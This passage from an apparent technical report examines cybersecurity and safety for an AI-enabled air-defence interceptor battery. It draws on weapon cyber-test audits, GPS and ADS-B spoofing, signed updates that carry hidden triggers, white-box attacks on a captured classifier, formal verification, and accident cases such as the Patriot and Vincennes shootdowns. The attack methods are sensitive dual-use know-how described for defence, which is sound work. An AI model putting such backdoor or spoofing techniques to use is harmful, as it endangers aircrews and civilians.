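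GAO's 2018 audit is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the most detailed public account of cybersecurity tests on weapons. Nearly all major weapons programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber vulnerabilities that could make their missions fail. One two-person team got into a weapon's systems in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one programme, engineers had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

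Detection was also poor. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. When another rebooted a system to simulate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. A third set off an intrusion alarm, but the alarm was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. A GAO follow-up in 2021 found that the department had begun to take the problem more seriously but was still awarding some weapons contracts without cybersecurity requirements.

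More recently, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in 2025, compared with 40 of 132 in fiscal years 2016 to 2024 (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Of the other six systems in 2025, four failed and two passed in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of progress, because the office assesses different systems each year and the 95% interval for the 12 systems in 2025 runs from 21% to 79%. Survivability also covers threats other than hacking.

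DOT&E reports two more encouraging signs from its Cyber Assessment Program, which ran more than 70 events in 2025. Red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there, and Navy ships with embedded cyber defenders reported more of the simulated attacks. But the office also says the red teams need more resources. DOT&E had already warned in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, its account of 2022, that shortages limited the teams' ability to imitate hostile states. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to weak red teams.

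The programme's authorised civilian posts fell from 10 to 5 in mid-2025 and were back to 9 by January 2026, according to GAO. Its methods for attacking AI-enabled systems are still in development. Outsiders may find the results harder to follow because the Pentagon removed links to its weapon-test reports in 2026, citing operational security. The annual reports were still online on 17 August, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

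The main network controls are separating systems and checking every request. In 2013, thieves reached the payment system of Target, a US retailer, through a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor, because it shared a network with less sensitive systems. At the battery, the maintenance laptop should not be able to reach fire control merely because both are on the airfield's network. In 2022, DOT&E found that checking each user and device at every step, an approach called zero trust, helped even commands that had only partly adopted it, provided they had well-trained defenders.

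### Supply chains and model updates

A digital signature protects an update on its way to the battery. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The battery recomputes the hash and checks the signature, so it can reject the file if someone has changed even one weight. A version counter stops an enemy from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw.

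The signature shows who released the file, but not whether it is safe. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a US company's network-management software before the company signed it. As many as 18,000 customers then installed a validly signed update that contained a backdoor. One defence is for two teams to build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. This is harder for a classifier, because training usually involves random choices, so two untampered runs rarely produce identical weights. Independent retesting is still worthwhile, but it can miss a hidden trigger.

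Hardware can also be compromised through the supply chain. In 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Most counterfeiters want money rather than sabotage, but buyers who miss a recycled chip sold as new could also miss one that has been altered. Buyers can reduce this risk by using the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors, tracing each batch, and inspecting samples.

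In July 2025, the US Department of Defense issued the second version of its guidance on these risks for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025). It covers the whole life of a system, from poisoned data and compromised hardware during acquisition to the destruction of model weights and test results at disposal. A weapon needs formal authorisation as a complete system, and its AI model goes through a separate security assessment. The evidence on the model, including the model's source, training background and test results, goes into the weapon's file. An authorising official then decides whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable.

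The guide gives advice on how to meet existing requirements and does not apply retroactively to systems in operation. It sets no universal standard for how much evidence is enough. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation unless the risk changes. This could leave a gap for the battery, because a retrained classifier could pass its security assessment and still misidentify more helicopters than before. Authorising officials are expected to consider a model's performance but are not responsible for it, so someone else must take that responsibility.

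Rules on AI-written code followed in September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department treats such code as "unverified input" and requires the same kinds of review and security testing as for human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function, which would include the battery's no-fire rule. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. For proprietary code, according to MeriTalk, they may use only AI tools that are formally authorised and meet the requirements in the 2025 guide. Part of the guide has therefore become binding.

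These rules make someone accountable, but they don't make reviewers faster. If AI triples the amount of code, a reviewer working the same hours has a third as much time for each line.

### Data links

Encryption hides the content of a message, while authentication shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it. In 2009, US officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from Predator drones, though they could not steer the aircraft. A forged steering command would be far more dangerous, so the battery's radio link needs authentication even if its contents are not secret. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp so that the interceptor can reject a recording of an old command.

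DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal year 2023. It did not publicly describe the systems involved.

Cryptography cannot prevent jamming, so when Cofer, Gacek and colleagues designed secure drones in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, they specified what a drone must do when it loses contact. If the battery's interceptor lost contact, it could turn towards an empty area and destroy itself. This would protect people on the ground, but an enemy could then defeat every interceptor with a jammer. Letting the interceptor follow its last valid instructions for a few more seconds might be a reasonable compromise, but only if its path then stays clear of civil traffic.

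### Satellite navigation

In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The drone wrongly calculated that it was climbing and began to descend, until a safety pilot took over. It relied on civil GPS signals, whose format is public. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, although an enemy can still jam them or record and rebroadcast them.

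An independent check is to measure the interceptor's own acceleration and calculate how far it has moved. This is called inertial navigation, and its errors grow with time. For a constant error a in measured acceleration, the position error after t seconds is:

½ · a · t²

With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the interceptor's inertial position estimate would be off by about 3 metres after its 25-second flight and 1,800 metres after ten minutes. Inertial navigation therefore suits a short-range interceptor much better than a drone that flies for hours. The interceptor could ignore any satellite position more than 20 metres from its inertial estimate, which would limit how far a false signal could pull it.

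The comparison works only if the interceptor keeps an inertial estimate that satellite data never corrects. Otherwise, a false signal that drifts slowly enough could shift both estimates together. The interceptor also needs a reliable starting position, which is easy to provide at a fixed battery because surveyors can measure the launcher's position in advance.

### False identification signals

Many civil aircraft broadcast their identity and position through ADS-B, a system that does not authenticate the broadcasts. In 2012, Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed that inexpensive radio equipment could make false aircraft appear on a receiver. DOT&E also examined weaknesses in transponders, the radios that aircraft use to identify themselves, during its 2025 events, but its public account gives no results.

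This conflicts with the earlier safety rule that fire control must block any launch at something broadcasting a civil identity. An enemy could put a small transmitter on a drone, broadcast a civil identity and fly it past the battery. The drone's speed might not give it away, since 40 metres per second is about 78 knots, a plausible speed for a light aircraft.

Fire control can compare the broadcast position with the radar track, which would expose a false aircraft that exists only in the broadcast. That check fails if a drone broadcasts its true position under a false name. However, the control tower may have no record of the flight, and the camera may show something far too small to carry a pilot. If these checks disagree with the broadcast, the battery could alert the operator and require a second person to approve any launch. This would weaken the safety rule slightly, but an absolute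 rule would protect every drone with a transmitter from being fired on.

Armed forces also use encrypted "friend or foe" signals, which are much harder to fake. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not reliably show that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be civilian, its equipment may be broken, or someone may be jamming the signal.

### Physical capture

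Iran captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact in December 2011. Iranian officials claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later displayed drones that closely resembled the RQ-170, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone of a similar design.

An enemy who captures a weapon can obtain its software as well as learn its physical design. With a copy of the classifier, the enemy could develop adversarial patterns in private using white-box methods, which usually succeed more often than blind attempts. The battery limits this danger by keeping its classifier on the ground, so an interceptor that lands unexploded contains a navigation receiver and a radio key but no model. By contrast, an attack drone that recognises targets by itself carries a copy of its model on every flight.

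Engineers can encrypt the stored weights and make the hardware erase its keys when someone opens the case. Each battery should have its own keys, so that losing one battery does not expose the others and the commander can cancel the stolen keys. A launcher that needs a fresh authorisation code would be harder for thieves to fire. A well-equipped laboratory with months to work might still defeat these protections. Replacing a stolen model takes longer than replacing a key because it requires retraining and retesting, so developers should assume during testing that the enemy already has the model.

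Storage and custody matter just as much. In nine tests sponsored by DOT&E in 2025, teams tried to get into military facilities in person and found weaknesses at several sites that gave access to computer networks. For the battery, the matching controls are locked storage, a record of everyone who handles each launcher and update device, and an inspection whenever either has been out of sight.

### HACMS and formally verified software

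Most security controls make attacks harder but not impossible. Formal verification can rule out some attacks by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input its assumptions allow.

DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Fisher, the programme's founding manager, describes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* how researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter. Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, the red team could take over the aircraft remotely.

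To rebuild the software, the engineers first modelled which components could send messages to which others, and proved that the design met its security requirements if each component met its own. They wrote critical components in a language that prevents common memory errors. The mission computer, which handled outside communications, ran seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs separate except where the design lets them communicate. The Little Bird's flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, but the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

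The red team then had six weeks of unrestricted access to the modified helicopter and failed to break in, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. Even when the engineers gave the team control of a non-essential part of the software, it could not spread further. DARPA recounts that the team attacked the helicopter in a later trial while it was flying with two test pilots aboard. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that malicious camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that attackers could also interrupt the quadcopter's camera over unprotected Wi-Fi without reaching its flight controls.

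This is unusually good evidence, because the red team had the design documents, source code and analysis results. Six weeks without a break-in would be much weaker evidence on its own, since another team might have succeeded with more time. The proofs give reasons why whole classes of attack should fail, and the red team checked the real aircraft for weaknesses the proofs didn't cover.

The protection has limits. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, and saw no easy remedy if an attacker steals that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that checking a message's form does not help when a properly formed message can cause harm. It also notes that the programme's verified autopilot was never widely used.

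Engineers could try to prove that, whatever the classifier outputs, the battery's fire control never sends a launch command without approval or when the predicted path crosses the no-fire sector. They could not prove that the classifier recognises every helicopter, because nobody can fully specify how helicopters look in pixels.

### AI-written proofs and AI-driven intrusion

Cost has been a major obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. AI models that write machine-checkable proofs could reduce that cost.

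A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to check that the specification describes what they want, because a correct proof of the wrong no-fire rule would be useless. A proof that the program has no memory errors would also not show that it enforces the rule. But a reviewer might need to read only one page of specification closely, instead of thousands of lines of code, which would ease the burden that the September 2026 rules place on human reviewers.

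AI could also make attacks easier by doing work that used to require a skilled person. Security assessments often judge an attack unlikely because few people have the skill to carry it out, and this would weaken that reasoning. The team should therefore give more weight to the access an attack needs than to the skill.

Slow repairs leave weapons more vulnerable to hacking. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI can help them exploit it before the weapon's engineers finish testing.

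The battery's own red team could also use AI models and repeat its attacks after each update. Surviving those attacks would be useful evidence, but it could go out of date as the models improve. A proof that fire control enforces the no-fire rule would remain valid as attackers improve, as long as its assumptions hold and nobody changes the code.

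## Accident investigations and the battlefield record

Hazard analysis, tests and trial attacks are used to predict failures. Accident investigators trace the causes of failures that have already happened, with real crews and often against a real enemy. In the two best-documented cases, air-defence crews mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for attackers. Neither weapon used machine learning, but most of the causes could recur in one that does.

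### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But Patriot batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

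The first aircraft lost was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The computer had applied its criteria correctly, and the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

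The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

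Identification failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado should have answered an encrypted request, but its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen did not know about the fault, so they could not use the procedures for flying home without working identification. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

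The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The board thought the same isolation might explain why the codes had not arrived. A fault tree that treated the air picture and the codes as independent safeguards would have left out this possible common cause.

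US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal says the operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and describes them as newly trained, whereas the British board calls them fully trained. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the board objected to what the training covered.

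On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that investigators traced the loss partly to operators at two Patriot batteries. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised crews' largely automatic operation of the Patriot, which suited a heavy missile attack. In 30 days of war, however, the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. As with the battery's classifier, a rule that works well when most objects are hostile can be dangerous when hostile objects are very rare.

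### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data and every button its operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used these records to compare what the crew believed with what their consoles had shown.

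| What the crew told the captain | What the recordings and other data showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter | It was an airliner, transmitting a civilian code |
| It was descending towards the ship | It had climbed steadily since take-off and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| It had veered off its route | It was inside the 20-mile-wide civil corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line |

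The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and its setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. A military code appeared once, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

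The altitude error is harder to explain. One crew member repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending while the console showed it climbing, and three others supported him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously rejects data that does not fit. The officer advising the captain had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. The captain's large screens could not show altitude.

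Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, since the aircraft was approaching, had ignored warnings and had come from a military airfield. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given what the captain had heard.

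The investigation's data also contradicted Crowe's initial public claims that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the recordings, investigators would have had matching accounts from four crew members of a descent that never happened.

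Airliners remain exposed to this kind of error. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, examines the Patriot and Iran Air cases and two later shootdowns: Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

### What carries over to machine learning

| Cause | Older case | How it could recur at the battery |
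|---|---|---|
| Categories that do not suit the place | Patriot criteria drawn from missiles worldwide | Engineers train the classifier on another region's air traffic |
| Silence taken as a sign of hostility | The Tornado sent no identification, and the airliner did not answer warnings | A light aircraft has its transponder off |
| Isolation | The Patriot crew lacked the wider air picture | The operator has no line to the civil control tower |
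| A display that omits a vital fact | The captain's large screens did not show altitude | The console shows "drone, 0.93" but not that the object is climbing away |
| Expectation of attack | Intelligence had warned the Vincennes of a possible raid | The operator has just heard that drones are on their way |

To fix the first cause, Patriot engineers could read the classification criteria and tighten them, whereas the battery's engineers would have to retrain the classifier on local pictures and test it again.

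In both older cases, a crew had authority over the launch and approved the wrong target. The Vincennes crew did so even though its sensor data was accurate. These cases weaken any claim that human approval is enough to prevent an unintended engagement, but they do not mean that the machine should decide. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, as Crowe pointed out, and the Patriot's computer mislabeled the Tornado first.

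In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Its strike group had arrived only a week before, and Houthi forces had just fired drones and cruise missiles at it sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

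### Test failures of uncrewed boats and aircraft

In July 2025, two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California. One had stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn. In a test some weeks earlier, an autonomous boat capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the sea. Saronic and BlackSea made the boats.

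TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) cites software faults, communication failures and human error. The OECD's incident monitor lists the events as AI incidents in *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). The label may fit a boat that steers itself, but the public accounts do not show that a learned component failed.

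In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported further failures of systems from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats running its software had shut down during a Navy exercise, its Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, and a test of its Anvil counter-drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The fire is the most relevant to the battery, because an interceptor could set fire to dry grass even if it correctly identified and destroyed a drone.

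Test failures are partly a sign that testing works. The Independent reports that the Pentagon told Reuters the boat trials were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". That is a reasonable defence if engineers find the cause of each failure and repeat the test before fielding, but the published accounts do not show whether they did.

### Jamming and AI guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most experience with drones under electronic attack. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. In February 2025 they estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jamming was one of several causes of these failures.

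AI terminal guidance is meant for the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. The pilot selects a target on the video, and software follows that patch of the picture and steers the drone towards it. Once the software locks on, losing the radio link no longer stops the attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

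The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The RUSI estimate implies that 20–40% of ordinary drones reached their targets, so the gain might be about twofold rather than sevenfold. Units that receive the newest drones may also have better pilots or choose easier targets, and nobody has published a randomized trial comparing the two kinds of drone.

These figures also measure only whether the drone hit the chosen target. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and the software guides the drone into it, the strike counts as a success. A pilot who loses the link to the drone also cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears. Some Ukrainian and Russian units avoid jamming by connecting the pilot to the drone with a long optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range and movement.

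### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No published official finding has established that AI caused the attack. The Pentagon had not released its report on the strike by October and planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

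Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their account. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still described it as part of one, although satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

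AI's reported role concerns how people used it. Staff were preparing targets with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence for planners. It cut hours of work to minutes in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The teams that assess civilian harm had been cut, and none of their members had reviewed the site.

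Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It later added a function that re-examines intelligence for signs that a target is invalid. This suggests that the check was technically possible, but it does not show that the original software malfunctioned.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But Central Command says humans kept the final authority over targets, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. If the anonymous accounts are right, the main technical failure was an old record, which could have led to the same strike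 without any AI.

The battery could fail in a similar way if a hospital near the airfield opened a helipad and nobody updated the no-fire sector. Fire control would then keep applying the old boundary. The crew might assume that the software checks its map, while the software's supplier assumes that the crew checks it.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Because a small mishap can spread fast, they need central control, but their complexity also requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could fully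 satisfy both needs.

A false alarm in 1979 fits the theory well. Someone fed training data into US missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the computers reported a major Soviet attack. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites this as a coincidence that people could hardly have predicted.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Their main examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These high-reliability organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank, and study small failures closely. They centralise authority in some situations and delegate it in others, and experienced operators may bypass a procedure when following it would be unsafe.

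Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied both theories to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He considered the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents and argued that removing people would make such accidents more harmful. A person who notices that they have hit the wrong target can stop, whereas an autonomous weapon may repeat the error until someone intervenes or it runs out of ammunition. Every weapon with the same software may make the same error. He thought high-reliability practices could reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

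His argument implies that the time needed to intervene matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the battery, in its mode for mass attacks, launches an interceptor every 5 seconds, and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the launches. The battery would launch four more interceptors in that time. Requiring approval for each launch would prevent this, but it could let part of a drone swarm through.

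Ding replies that both theories start too late because they focus on how armed forces operate a weapon after receiving it. Many of the decisions that matter for safety are made years earlier, when officials write requirements and contractors design software. One study of military aviation accidents estimated that 70–90% of such decisions were made during concept development.

He illustrates the point with another Patriot failure. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one-tenth has no exact binary form, so each count was short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the error was:

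100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the flaw and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The effect of long running times on the flaw was therefore foreseeable. Closer contact between the soldiers and the programmers might have removed the bug, which better discipline at the battery would not have done.

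Ding supports this theory with the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. He contrasts these with the 2021 Kabul evacuation, where software developers worked in short cycles with the software's users. The cases are useful evidence that design choices contribute to accidents. But three of the four are accidents, so they cannot show how often software bought in the same way did not lead to an accident.

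Another objection to Scharre's reading is that several causes of the Tornado's loss were already known or easy to find. Exercises had exposed the poor identification system, and an inspection would have revealed the missing codes. Calling an accident with those causes "normal" is too forgiving. Perrow's theory is more convincing as a warning that fixing every known fault will still leave combinations that nobody has considered. A 2017 CNAS report by John Hawley, an Army psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mixture of human and machine failures.

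### What cases cannot show

Case evidence is good for finding chains of causes and interactions that designers neglected. A table of failure modes for the Patriot might have listed a failed transponder and a missing radio, but the Tornado's loss showed how these could combine with broad criteria for classifying targets and a crew trained to fire early. One well-documented case is enough to prove that such a chain is possible.

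An accident investigation cannot usually show how likely the chain of events was, because that requires knowing how often people used the weapon without an accident. The Patriot is a partial exception. It had two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. This estimate is crude because some flights never came near a Patriot while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of separate sightings. The rate also comes from only one war and one version of the software.

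Near misses would provide more data, but most never become public. Suppose the battery's operator rejects 90 false alarms in a month and approves none. The accident record is empty, although the classifier has endangered 90 harmless objects. If the operator tires and starts catching mistakes only at the last second, the record stays empty until someone is killed. Outsiders know about the Gettysburg's near miss largely because the ship had shot down another aircraft minutes earlier.

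Secrecy and delay also limit what investigators can learn from each other. The British inquiry into the Tornado waited for a study of the aircraft's identification equipment and had trouble getting US technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The US Army investigated how an Iranian drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected in March 2026 and killed six soldiers. More than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages are completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report also gives little analysis of what the Army should change.

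The findings of an accident report depend partly on who investigates. Ding notes that military investigation boards usually consist of operators, who may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials, so the boards rarely examine how a system was designed. A count of causes across published reports could therefore overstate crew error and understate bad requirements.

### Proposals for incident reporting

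The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database are public collections of AI incidents reported in the press. They are useful for finding cases but unsuitable for counting them, because they depend on journalists hearing about an event and use loose definitions. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes Ricks's article on the F/A-18 shot down by a Patriot, although the Patriot had no machine-learned component.

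Civil aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from US pilots, controllers and others. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA does not regulate or employ most of the people who report, which makes it easier for them to admit mistakes.

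An armed force could run a classified version through an office outside both the chain of command and the weapons programmes. The Vincennes tapes suggest what each report should preserve. For the battery, that would include the pictures and track data, the classifier's scores and version, what the console displayed, and what the operator pressed and when. Investigators could then replay the event on the same model and find out whether the classifier, the display or the operator went wrong. The main objection is that a database of failures would be very valuable to an enemy. It would therefore need strict access controls, which would make it harder to share lessons with allies and suppliers.

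In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near each other and how to communicate after an incident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warships in 1972. Such an agreement could stop an accident from starting a war, but it would not require anyone to disclose why a classifier had failed.

In the US Congress, a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft would seek to compel the release of that report and other civilian-harm investigations. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline by leaving the investigation open. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon maintained in October that the investigation was still under way, so the 30 days would not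 have begun. A deadline that runs from the date of the strike, with an interim report if necessary, would be harder to avoid.

Any scheme would also need to record ordinary use. If the battery's reports of near misses rise from 5 a month to 10, the classifier may have become worse, traffic may have doubled, or operators may have become more willing to report. Logging every track the battery processes would show whether traffic had doubled, and replaying a random sample of those tracks could help distinguish a worse classifier from more willing operators.

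## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to notice that the Patriot's computer was wrong. Narrower classification criteria might have prevented the false alarm. System safety engineers prefer safeguards like this, which do not depend on a person acting correctly under pressure.

### The order of preference

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The following example shows how they could apply this order to the hazard that the battery's classifier labels an air ambulance as a drone.

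| Measure | Example at the battery |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Move the launcher so that no interceptor can reach the air ambulances' routes |
| Change the design | Replace the explosive warhead with a net, which is less likely to kill a helicopter's crew |
| Add a protective device | Have fire control block launches into the no-fire sector |
| Warn | Sound an alarm at the console when an air ambulance takes off nearby |
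| Train | Have operators practise recognising helicopters seen head-on |

Moving the launcher protects the air ambulance whether or not the operator is tired, but it might leave one side of the airfield undefended. A net might not stop a large drone. Because each measure has its own ways of failing, engineers usually combine several.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) makes 36 short recommendations for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. Most of them also make sense for the battery. A programme can depart from a recommendation if it documents an engineering reason, but the official who accepts the risk should approve any departure that increases the risk.

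### Limits on engagements

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. The 2021 precepts add that an autonomous function should engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.

| Limit | Setting | Failure it addresses | How it can fail |
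|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Small drones only | Attacks on crewed aircraft | The classifier mislabels a helicopter |
| Area | No-fire sector over the civil approach | Debris or interceptors near airliners | The map is out of date |
| Duration | Mass-attack mode ends after five minutes | A mode left on after the attack | The crew renews it out of habit |
| Number | Four launches, then the operator must renew | The same error repeated on many tracks | Decoys use up the allowance |

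The limit on target type is the weakest because it depends on the classifier, the component most likely to be wrong. Fire control could add limits based on what the radar measures directly, such as refusing to engage any object above 300 metres or faster than 60 metres per second. These limits would protect most civil traffic, but not a helicopter coming in to land.

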